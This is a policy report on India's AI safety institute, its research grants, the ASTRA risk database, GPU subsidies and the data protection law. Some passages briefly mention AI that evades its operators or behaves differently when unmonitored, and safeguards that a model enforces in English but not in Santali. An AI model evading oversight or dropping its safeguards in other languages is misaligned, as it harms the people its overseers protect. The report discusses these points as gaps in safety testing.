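The institute has a hub-and-spoke structure. The hub is IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, and the spokes are universities, laboratories and companies that do the research on their own premises. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described the institute as "incubated" by the Mission, under the Safe and Trusted AI part of its programme.

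In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners. Each one it chose would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub would assign each cell work based on its strengths. Almost any Indian organisation with AI expertise could apply, including startups and government agencies. IndiaAI later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July.

The Mission also pays for individual research projects, which it selects through open calls. It had picked eight before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so the institute took over a research programme it had not designed.

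IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks: to develop Indian tools and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), to write frameworks and guidelines suited to India, to train people, and to "strengthen India's preparedness for next-generation AI systems". Only the last task seems to refer to frontier models, and IndiaAI did not explain what preparedness would involve. The Guidelines later added voluntary evaluation of systems to the institute's tasks.

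The institute cannot enforce anything. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked the government whether it saw the planned institute as an adviser rather than a regulator. Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave a written reply, published as the Rajya Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It covers India's place in a Stanford ranking, the country's share of GitHub projects and the towns due to get data laboratories. It mentions a consultation on how the institute should work but does not answer O'Brien's question. The mandate that followed includes no power to inspect a company, demand a model or delay a release.

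### Money, staff and output

In a second written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024) on the same day, the government put the budget for Safe and Trusted AI at ₹20.46 crore (about 2.5 million US dollars), or 0.2 per cent of the ₹10,371.92 crore for the whole Mission over five years. That money also has to cover the research projects, so the institute's own share must be smaller. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget of the institutes in the international network at 10 million dollars, with a few dozen staff each.

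The government can spend less than it allocates. The Mission as a whole spent only ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), and the government cut its estimate for the following year from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. Neither figure shows how much has reached safety researchers.

IndiaAI's announcement of the institute's launch and its call for partners do not name a director or give a headcount or separate budget. The ministry's October 2025 release on new projects does not name the organisations that were awarded cells. None of these documents mentions a published evaluation of any model. The institute may have staff and partners that the ministry has not announced, but outsiders have little besides the research projects to judge it by.

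The number of projects has stopped growing. The first call produced eight and the second five, for a total of thirteen by October 2025. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, gave the same number a year later in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The second call alone drew more than 400 proposals, so a shortage of applicants does not explain the lack of growth.

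Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, complained in the same article that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". The first task on the institute's list includes benchmarks. Vatsa is criticising the programme from inside, since his university has a share in two of the thirteen grants.

### What the thirteen projects study

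The annex to Prasada's answer lists the first eight projects, and the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the other five. The projects are grouped below by subject, based on their titles.

| Subject | Projects | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Synthetic data to correct biased datasets; bias in health care; tools for assessing fairness; gender bias in language models that advise farmers | IIT Roorkee; National Institute of Technology Raipur; IIIT Delhi with the Telecommunication Engineering Center; Digital Futures Lab with Karya |
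| Deepfake detection | Saakshya, a detection and governance system; AI Vishleshak, for video, audio and forged signatures; real-time detection of cloned voices | IIT Jodhpur with IIT Madras; IIT Mandi with Himachal Pradesh's forensic service; IIT Kharagpur |
| Machine unlearning | Removing learned material from generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| Privacy | Machine learning that protects personal data | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi and IIT Dharwad with the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
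| Explainability | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology with Mindgraph |
| Auditing and governance tests | ParakhAI, a toolkit for audits with public participation; Track-LLM, for transparency and risk assessment | Civic Data Labs; Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham with the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| Security testing | Anvil, which attacks generative models to find weaknesses | Globals ITES with IIIT Dharwad |
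| Watermarking | None | None |

The empty row is odd because "Watermarking & Labelling" was the first theme listed in the second call. None of the five winners came under risk assessment and management, another theme of that call, and three of them detect deepfakes.

No project title mentions dangerous capabilities, deception by a model or loss of control, though a few of the methods could help address them. Machine unlearning removes selected knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, and researchers elsewhere have tried it on knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. A tool such as Anvil might show how easily an attacker's prompts can get past a model's safeguards. But testing a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen requires specialists in biology as well as software, and testing whether it behaves differently when nothing indicates that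 it is being monitored requires experiments designed for that purpose. The public descriptions of the thirteen projects mention neither biology specialists nor experiments of this kind.

### ASTRA, a catalogue of Indian risks

The most detailed Indian attempt to classify AI safety risks came from outside the institute. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk database published in February, was written mostly at Ashoka University and funded by the EkStep Foundation, a philanthropic body. It argues that foreign catalogues miss what goes wrong in India, where AI often reaches people through public services and many users have weak internet connections or speak languages that the models handle badly. The Guidelines had called for an Indian risk framework based on evidence of harm, and *ASTRA* shows what one might look like.

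The team derived its risk categories from cases. It collected research and press reports about AI in India, giving priority to digital public services, and looked for the fields in which risks came up most often. It chose lending, education, law, agriculture and health care, though this first version concentrates on lending and education. The researchers listed the cases in each field and decided, over several rounds of discussion, which counted as safety risks. They then grouped similar cases into categories and recorded when each risk arises, who causes it and whether anyone intended it. Finally, they merged the results from all the fields into one list.

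Their test for a safety risk is whether a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A loan model that marks down lower-caste applicants passes the test, because better training data would help. So does a model that makes malicious deepfakes, since its developer could have built in safeguards. An autonomous weapon that kills the people it was aimed at fails, because it is working as designed. Unemployment caused by AI is also meant to fail, because it is a problem of society that no software update would solve, but the final list still includes a category for it.

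The result is a list of 37 kinds of risk, many of them specific enough to be useful to an Indian regulator. Bank chatbots can invent Reserve Bank circulars. Face-recognition attendance systems can fail to upload records when the connection drops, so a government database marks the school as closed until it returns. Debt-collection bots can send shaming messages to borrowers who are already desperate. An auditor working only from an American or European list could easily miss all of these.

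Only one entry in the database concerns dangerous capabilities. It describes a model that learns from published research how to design harmful biological compounds and gives non-experts step-by-step instructions. Its summary has a "frontier risks" category, but the Indian example there is a credit-scoring model that rejects people without explaining why.

Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately left catastrophic risks out of their database because these "remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape". The excluded risks include superintelligence that escapes human oversight and systems that seize resources in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They also left out digital colonialism, except where it causes an observable safety incident in a particular Indian system. The database therefore largely omits both catastrophe and dependency, the two fears that compete for attention in Delhi.

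The team left AI that escapes oversight because its developers trained it badly out of its first catalogue, for lack of Indian evidence. A first catalogue has to leave some risks out, but this exclusion is hard to defend on the team's own terms. Such an AI has a design flaw that a better version could in principle have avoided, so it passes the team's test for a safety risk. Some of the entries the team kept, including those on biological compounds and on a foreign hacking group that poisons loan data, read as scenarios rather than reports of events. If a plausible scenario is enough for poisoned loan data, it should be enough for an AI agent that evades its operators. The test also depends on people still being alive and in control to install the better version.

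The team plans to estimate how often each kind of harm occurs and how bad it is from incident reports as they come in, and it suggests that regulators could use the scores to decide which models to approve. This would work for faulty loan decisions, which happen in large numbers, but not for a disaster that has not happened yet, because there are no reports of it. The Guidelines have the same weakness because they rely on evidence of harm.

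### Whether the institute exists

In a February 2026 interview, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of the institute as an existing body, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026). A government release in July did the same, according to Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary for civil-service candidates. But on 1 October, the Hindustan Times published a column headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

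Shrivastava's remarks six days later largely explain the contradiction. Business Standard paraphrased him as saying that the Mission intended to add more safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution". Two paraphrased words are limited evidence, but Shrivastava is also a joint secretary in MeitY and had no obvious reason to play down his own programme. Most likely, by October 2026 the institute had a name, a mandate and a call for partners, but the government had not yet formally constituted it.

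The column defined safety institutes more strictly, as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. Nothing the government has published shows the Indian institute testing models for risk, and the thirteen projects develop ways to measure risk only for everyday harms.

Making the institute a formal body would be the easiest change. MeitY created its AI governance group in April with a short executive order, and a similar order could give the institute a director, permanent staff and the authority to sign agreements with other governments, though this alone would change little.

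Access to models before release is harder. The British and American institutes have tested some models early because the developers agreed. Indian law does not require developers to share anything, and an American company would be reluctant to send an unreleased model to several university cells with different security arrangements. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models also showed that a company's consent may not be enough.

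The worst shortage is of people who can test for severe risks, because the other two gaps matter less without them. India could start such testing now, without anyone's permission, on strong models that anyone can download. A team that found something important in those models would have a better case for early access to closed ones. The team would need a secure central laboratory, though, because detailed results on how a model helps with a pathogen are themselves dangerous, and the institute's hub-and-spoke design spreads the work across many campuses.

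People in the industry have reached similar conclusions. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, opposed binding rules on models for now but thought India's immediate priority was the ability to test AI systems independently. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured wanted a regulator that could demand tests and delay a release. Padmanabhuni specialises in AI testing, so he has an interest in making it mandatory, but Mangalwedhe also wants testing despite disagreeing with him about regulation. Ravindran and Joshi similarly called for daily inspections by independent experts. Ravindran's committee had assigned testing work to the institute ten months earlier, and he is unlikely to have called for inspections if he thought the institute was already doing that work.

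### The case for an institute built the Indian way

The loose design reflects a worry that was common in Delhi before the institute was named. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri 2024) described two camps. One thought an Indian institute would give poorer countries a voice in global standards and supply technical skills the government lacked. The other, which included policymakers as well as companies, feared it would become one more regulator in a crowded field and suspected India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

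Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, tried to satisfy both. He proposed a centre, not necessarily called an institute, based at a leading technical university or an incubation hub and linked to existing groups of innovators. It would leave regulation to the ministries. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there with Germans and Americans on uses of AI in farming, water or health, with cheap computing power and open models adapted to local data.

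The government adopted the parts of this plan that kept the institute out of regulation and close to the universities, but it has done less with the international part. IndiaAI addressed its call for partners to Indian institutions and entities registered under Indian law, which leaves little room for foreign laboratories.

Good evidence supports Chaudhuri's view that India should not simply copy the British model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the existing safety institutes focus on frontier models and have no means of examining systems already in use, such as software that scores welfare claimants. Their organisation, Eticas, does audits and wants funders to pay for more, but the gap they describe is real. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems across the Global South in ten years. The three academic audits they found in India all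 tested commercial face or speech recognition. When Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the state of Telangana uses to match people's records, it could not get access.

This evidence also counts against the institute as it stands. Telangana's system is the kind of local problem an Indian institute should examine, but an institute without powers would have no more right to inspect the system than Amnesty had. Grants for audit tools do not help much if nobody can use the tools on the systems that matter.

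The other difficulty is that this design gives severe harms no attention. Everyday harms leave traces without an institute looking for them. Borrowers complain, journalists investigate and judges hear cases, which is how ASTRA could compile its list largely from published material. A model's ability to help with a biological attack leaves no such traces until someone uses it, so testing is the only way to detect it beforehand. No banking or telecoms regulator has that job, and if the safety institute does not do it, probably nobody in the civilian government will.

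Chaudhuri wanted his centre to meet the safety needs set out at the Bletchley Park summit on frontier risks, but all the uses he named were in development. One institute can pursue both aims. Padmanabhuni pointed out that tests in India must allow for language, accent and caste, and language also matters when testing for severe risks. Safeguards that work in English can fail in languages with less training data, and Indian researchers are well placed to test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will answer it in Santali.

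### Outside the international network

India attended the summits at Bletchley Park and, in May 2024, in Seoul. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, and Chaudhuri reported that experts increasingly believed this group might set global standards. India is not a member, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who count eleven members in 2026 and name Kenya and Singapore as the only ones from the Global South. They mention the membership only in passing, and their total matches the number that signed up in Seoul, so they may have missed a recent change. No Indian official quoted in the autumn of 2026 suggested that the membership had changed.

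India has therefore had no seat in the group where other governments compare their methods for testing frontier models. The October column warned that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. Shrivastava made a similar complaint about the talks between Washington and Beijing that autumn, saying that India and other countries must be part of the consultations that produce the rules. India cannot do much about being left out of a meeting between two other powers, but it has more control over its position in the network, where its own delay in setting up the institute leaves it without an obvious body to send.

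## The compute mission

In planning the IndiaAI Mission, the government budgeted 223 times as much money for computing power as for AI safety. The five-year budget, which MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) gives in crore (units of ten million rupees), totals about 1.2 billion US dollars.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0 |
| Innovation centre, to develop Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0 |
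| Startup finance | 1,942.50 | 18.7 |
| Training and fellowships | 882.94 | 8.5 |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6 |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9 |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10,371.92 | |

Spending has lagged far behind this plan. The budget for 2026–27 is ₹1,000 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution. If MeitY spends all of it, the Mission will have used about 18 per cent of its money in three years. The institution also put the computing subsidy "disbursed" by February 2026 at over ₹1,100 crore, which is more than the whole Mission was due to have spent by the end of March. Officials must have approved much of that sum but not yet paid it. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, an undated page on the scheme's website, gives ₹1,326 crore as "allocated", which does not imply that the money has been paid.

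### How the state buys computing time

The government recruits private cloud companies rather than buying most of the chips itself. It makes the companies compete on price and pays part of the customer's bill. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do the enormous number of simple calculations that AI needs.

MeitY invited applications in August 2024. Each company had to offer at least 1,000 chips through its cloud service, NDTV reported, citing the tender document. Nineteen companies applied, and officials opened the price bids of the ten that passed a technical review. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) names the ten, among them Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services. For each type of chip, the lowest bid became the price, and other bidders could supply that type only if they matched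 it. Contracts last three years, with a possible fourth. New companies can apply every quarter if they match or undercut the existing prices.

The average lowest bid was ₹115 per GPU-hour (one chip for one hour), according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). The state pays up to 40 per cent, which can reduce the user's price to about ₹69. This is close to the ₹65 officials were quoting by late 2025. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) describes the ₹65 rate as nearly one third of the global average.

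Prices vary widely around the average. In January 2025 the lowest hourly bid was ₹50 for Nvidia's small L4 chip and ₹170 for one version of its H100, a standard chip for training large models. A startup that rented 64 of those H100s for a week, or 10,752 GPU-hours, would be billed about ₹1.83 million, of which the state would pay ₹0.73 million. At MeitY's listed market price of ₹480 an hour, the same week would cost ₹5.16 million. Competition between bidders would therefore save the startup far more than the subsidy does, although large customers rarely pay list prices.

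The government changed the terms in the autumn of 2026. An official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that in the latest round, which covers 10,000 new GPUs, the state would buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and allocate it as applications arrived. At the old average of ₹115 per GPU-hour, this would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the Mission's entire computing budget. The government will presumably pay less for such a long commitment, or recover some of the money from users, but it is taking on a risk that the providers used to carry.

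This strengthens an objection that Sahdev (2026) raised in August in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. He argued that computing gets cheaper without government help, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. He also pointed out that chips age quickly. That second point had limited force while the state paid by the hour, because the providers owned the chips, but it matters more once the state has paid for time in 2031 on a 2026 chip.

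### Who gets the chips

Researchers, students, startups, small businesses and public bodies may apply. IndiaAI asks researchers for an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal. Startups need official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. These rules screen out people who might waste the subsidy, but they would also exclude a gifted newcomer with no papers or investors.

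An applicant logs in with a government digital identity, waits for officials to check the documents, and submits a proposal with a technical plan, expected impact and estimated cost. Requests below 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval. Larger ones go to a committee, which accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the following month.

Five thousand GPU-hours would run eight GPUs for 26 days, which is enough to adapt an existing model for a narrow task. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, which received 4,096 H100s for a large language model, would use that many GPU-hours in about 73 minutes.

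In February 2026 the scheme had just over 300 users, and only 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs were in use, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). The institution suspected paperwork was to blame and proposed vouchers that developers could spend with any compliant cloud company. Demand was still weak in October, when a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government planned to let providers sell spare capacity to customers worldwide.

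Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be true, because a company that needs a thousand linked chips next week gets little help from idle ones that are scattered across several data centres and require approval to use.

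### What the count of 38,000 includes

The government's total was 38,000 GPUs in October 2025 and had barely changed by the spring. The last exact official figure was 38,231, which the junior IT minister gave Parliament on 25 March, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The pool also has 1,050 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Sahdev still wrote of "more than 38,000" GPUs in August. A June headline in Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) gave the number as 45,000, which matches none of the official counts.

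Officials have promised far more than this. In February 2026 Vaishnaw announced 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India, a government website. The round that officials described in October was for half that number. The long-term target is 100,000, according to PIB.

GPUs that the government describes as "onboarded", its usual term, are also not necessarily running. By June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The gap may have closed since, but some of the GPUs that looked idle in February 2026 may not have been installed yet.

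### The Indian models

Most of the subsidy goes to a few companies that build foundation models, large general models that other developers adapt. These companies can get computing free, while other users pay at least 60 per cent of the price. The Takshashila Institution found that over 85 per cent of the computing subsidy had gone to Indian generative models.

More than 500 teams applied, and the government has chosen 20 proposals, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. By August 2026 four of the builders had released something:

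| Builder | Released by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) |
| BharatGen, led by IIT Bombay | Multilingual foundation models |
| Gnani.AI | A speech-to-speech model |
| Avataar AI | A video generation model |

The other builders include Soket AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra. The companies keep the intellectual property, and the Takshashila Institution notes that they have no duty to share their models or data. The models, none of which is a frontier model, are meant to serve people whom American developers serve badly, such as a farmer who speaks Maithili and cannot read.

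Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put the cost of Sarvam's project at ₹246.71 crore, of which the state would cover ₹98.68 crore. At ₹139 an hour, the lowest six-month bid for that type of chip, the full project cost would buy about 17.7 million GPU-hours, or six months on all 4,096 chips. That is nearly twice the official total of 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which ANI reported in August. The official total probably leaves out the foundation models, which are the largest users.

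### Could India train a frontier model?

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run of 10^26 operations is a reasonable mark for frontier training, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses it as the threshold. To see how long India's pool would need, assume that all 38,000 chips are H100s. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second but reaches only 40 per cent of it in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The pool then performs

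38,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.52 × 10^19 operations a second,

and 10^26 operations take about 6.6 million seconds, or 76 days.

Nobody could do this, because the chips belong to more than a dozen companies in different places, and a large training run needs chips with very fast links between them. The government has also promised the computing time to hundreds of projects. The pool includes weaker chips too, such as the L4, which is roughly an eighth as fast as an H100. Of the 18,693 GPUs in the first bidding round, Business Standard counts 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the similar H200s. The table applies the same 40 per cent to more realistic cases.

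| Computing power | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| All 38,000 GPUs, if they were H100s in one cluster | 76 |
| The 14,376 H100s and H200s from the first round, in one cluster | 201 |
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s | 706 |
| The government's own planned machine in Delhi | 2,630 |
| An American cluster of 200,000 H100s | 14 |

By August 2026 the government had ordered the Delhi machine, which would perform about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second. It would need more than seven years. The exact speed depends on the type of arithmetic behind the official figure, but no plausible correction would make it a frontier machine.

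The last row is roughly the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, in early 2025. American companies have since built larger clusters. Chinese clusters are harder to measure, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that China had about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and the United States about 75 per cent. India's public pool is useful for research and Indian-language models, but it is far too small for India to compete with either country in building frontier models.

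Private companies may change this before the state does. Yotta, one of the Mission's providers, plans to order 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 of its GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, 45,000 of them in one cluster could do the 10^26 run in 64 days. Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* (2026) describes a smaller order for a site in Hyderabad. Turning an order into a working cluster takes time, and the owners may rent the chips to thousands of customers who run existing models. Still, a frontier-scale training run in India is now plausible.

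### Where India still depends on others

All of these chips come from abroad. American companies designed every type in the first round, and Digital India acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", an unnamed country that must be Taiwan. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme worth ₹1.27 lakh crore, as Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reported. That is about twelve times the budget of the whole AI Mission. The programme will not replace Nvidia's chips soon. The first programme's most ambitious project, Tata's plant at Dholera in Gujarat, was planned around 28-nanometre technology, several generations behind the process used to make the H100.

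India also relies on foreign cloud companies. The Mission's own price list includes Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, offered by an Indian reseller. Google is building a 15 billion dollar AI centre in Visakhapatnam, and Amazon is investing 8.3 billion dollars in Maharashtra. These data centres will be subject to Indian law, but their owners will also have to obey the US government.

American policy on chip exports has been unstable. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. India was in the middle group, below allies such as Britain and Japan. India could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, or twice as many if it signed an agreement with Washington, and individual companies could apply for higher limits. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies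 had to comply. Yotta's order alone would have exceeded India's limit under the rule unless the company had won special status. In January 2026, American officials loosened controls further by agreeing to consider H200 sales to China case by case, after years of blocking sales of chips that powerful to China.

Both changes loosened the rules, and Yotta's plans suggest that Indian companies could buy chips freely in August 2026. But India had little say in either decision, and a later US administration could reverse them just as quickly. Officials who remember Washington's refusal to sell India a top supercomputer in the 1980s see this as reason enough to stock up on chips.

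The stock of chips offers some protection. Indian agencies immediately lost access to Anthropic's newest models because those models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Chips in a Mumbai data centre would keep working after an export ban, at least until they wore out or needed software from the manufacturer. India could still use them to run Sarvam's models or foreign models that anyone can download, but they could not replace a frontier model that India had never been able to copy.

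### Safety conditions on public computing

The scheme's designers treated a shortage of computing power as the danger. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told industry leaders that India would expand its capacity because this was "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). This view makes sense for a state that owns few large clusters and has almost no frontier training to supervise. For the same reason, a worldwide cap on computing power, which Indian strategists have begun to discuss, would restrict American and Chinese companies long before Indian ones.

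Developers of Indian models do not appear to need a safety test to get public money. When MeitY invited proposals in January 2025, it said it would judge them on the team, technical approach, timetable, uses, scalability and finances. Under "ethical compliance" it asked applicants to follow the data protection law and the main internet statute and to reduce bias. None of the criteria covers whether a model could help someone make a weapon or would deceive its users. The computing portal is no stricter, since the safeguards IndiaAI lists there, such as multi-factor authentication and regular audits, protect accounts from misuse. Grant agreements with individual companies could contain further conditions, but officials have not announced any.

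MeitY could enforce a test without a new law. It already pays foundation-model grants in instalments as builders reach agreed milestones, and passing the test could be one of those milestones. It may also soon be a shareholder. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the state would receive a small stake in return for its computing support. Because MeitY approves the GPU-hours, it can also estimate how much computing goes into each model, a number that regulators elsewhere must get from the companies.

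That number would also help keep the burden small. Testing a speech model for knowledge of pathogens would waste time, and startups already complain about delays. The 5,000 GPU-hours that bring a request before the committee amount to only about 7 × 10^21 operations on H100s, so a safety threshold should be much higher. Sarvam could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in its six months, a quarter of the frontier mark, and the real figure must be lower because experiments and failed runs use up part of the time. Only a handful of the 20 projects would need serious testing. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could practise on them using the Mission's idle chips, with the developers' cooperation guaranteed by contract. The committee behind the Guidelines had recommended access to computing power for safety testing.

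Such a condition would not cover the strongest models used in India, which are foreign, or anyone who rents Indian chips at the commercial price. The second gap may grow, because the government wants providers to sell spare capacity worldwide, and the officials who described the plan did not mention any check on what foreign customers would train. MeitY could close much of this gap by requiring providers, in the next contracts, to identify large customers and report very large training runs.

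The subsidy gives the government less influence as AI developers raise money elsewhere. Sarvam's latest funding round was for $300 million, more than 25 times the subsidy in its first grant. A company with that much cash can rent chips directly from Yotta without submitting a proposal to the committee.

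## The data protection law

India subsidises the computing power that goes into AI models, and it regulates some of the data through the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the Act), which Parliament passed in August 2023. MeitY issued the detailed rules in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 submissions, according to PIB. Unlike the Guidelines, the Act carries penalties, which go up to ₹250 crore (a little under 30 million US dollars). But most of the Act takes effect only in May 2027, and in mid-November 2026 the regulator still had no members.

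### Consent, large data holders and penalties

India Code's official text, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), covers digital data about any identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to process such data is a "data fiduciary", and may process it only with the person's consent or for one of nine "legitimate uses", such as responding to a medical emergency. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. If a telemedicine app asks for a patient's contact list and she agrees, that part of her consent has no effect, because a doctor can treat her without it. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it.

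Tying consent to a purpose is awkward for AI developers, who often reuse data. A hospital that collected identifiable X-rays to treat patients would have to ask the patients for consent again before training a diagnostic model on the images.

The government can designate large or sensitive data holders as "significant" data fiduciaries, based on factors such as the volume of data and the risks to elections and state security. These fiduciaries must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. Rediff's *India DPDP Rules* adds that they must assess their impact on people's rights every year and check that their algorithmic software does not endanger those rights. This is one of the few places where Indian law will require a company to examine its own algorithms. But the Act's rights mostly concern accessing, correcting and erasing data, so a company could pass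 the check without learning much about what its model can do.

The highest penalty is for failing to take reasonable security precautions. The maximum is ₹200 crore for concealing a data breach or mishandling children's data, ₹150 crore for neglecting the extra duties of large data holders, and ₹50 crore for most other violations. The government can double these limits by notification. European law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, which would cost a large American developer far more. The Indian penalties don't go to the people harmed, and the Act will also repeal the section of the 2000 internet statute that lets them claim compensation when a company is careless with sensitive data.

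| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the creation of the Data Protection Board, and a change to the right-to-information law |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies that handle people's permissions for them |
| 13 May 2027 | Consent, companies' duties, individual rights, transfers abroad, exemptions, penalties and most of the Board's powers |

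The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas counts from the Gazette's publication, which came a day later and would move the last date to 14 May. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, MYND Integrated Solutions' list of all 23 rules, uses 13 May.

### A board without members

The Data Protection Board will investigate complaints and impose the fines. The Act requires it to function as an independent body, but the central government appoints its members, for renewable terms of two years, and must approve its hiring of staff. A member who wants a second term has a reason not to displease the government. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, treats the Board as an exception to the common belief that regulators created by law are independent.

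On 6 May 2026 MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board of India. It had not completed the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The Board therefore had nobody to approve companies' applications to become consent managers when MeitY's Secretary launched the website for submitting them that day (Rijo, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, 2026).

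*India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports that courts were already referring litigants to the Board by August. The Act bars civil courts from hearing matters within the Board's powers. If the Board's seats are still empty in May 2027, a person with a complaint may have little choice but to file a constitutional petition in a High Court, which few can afford.

### When a company scrapes the Indian web

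Suppose a company copies ten million Indian web pages in June 2027 to train a language model. Three of the pages are about a nurse in Nagpur: her own blog, a newspaper report about a strike she led, and a leaked hospital list with her phone number.

The Act applies to any company, Indian or foreign, that trains its model in India. If the company trains abroad, the Act applies only when the processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. An American developer that sells a chatbot to people in India probably meets this test, although its lawyers could argue that training a model and selling access to it are separate activities. A laboratory that trains abroad and has no customers in India can copy all three pages without falling under the Act.

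The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and one of its illustrations is a woman who blogs her views. It also does not apply to data that someone else was legally required to publish, such as the names of company directors in a public register.

The newspaper report is different because the nurse did not publish it and no law required the newspaper to. The company therefore needs her consent or a legitimate use, and none of the nine legitimate uses covers commercial scraping. In Europe, developers can argue that their "legitimate interests" outweigh the person's, but the Indian Act has no such ground. Read literally, the Act would require the company to ask permission from everyone named in every news story it copied. The same rule applies to the leaked list. A scraping program can seldom tell who put a piece of information online or whether the person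 agreed, so the company can't reliably separate the blog from the leaked list.

The company's best defence is the exemption for research. The Act does not apply to processing that is "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes", provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work meets standards set out in the rules. The *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules* from DSCI, an industry body for data security, links this exemption to Rule 16, whose standards include collecting only necessary data and keeping it secure. Nothing in the exemption limits it to universities or non-commercial work, so a company could describe training a model as research.

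That argument is plausible for an experimental model but weaker for a product the company sells by subscription. It would fail if the company used the scraped pages to decide whether to offer the nurse a loan. The Guidelines list the scope of both exemptions, for public data and for research, among the open questions about AI training. A court or the Board will have to settle the scope of each unless the government does so first.

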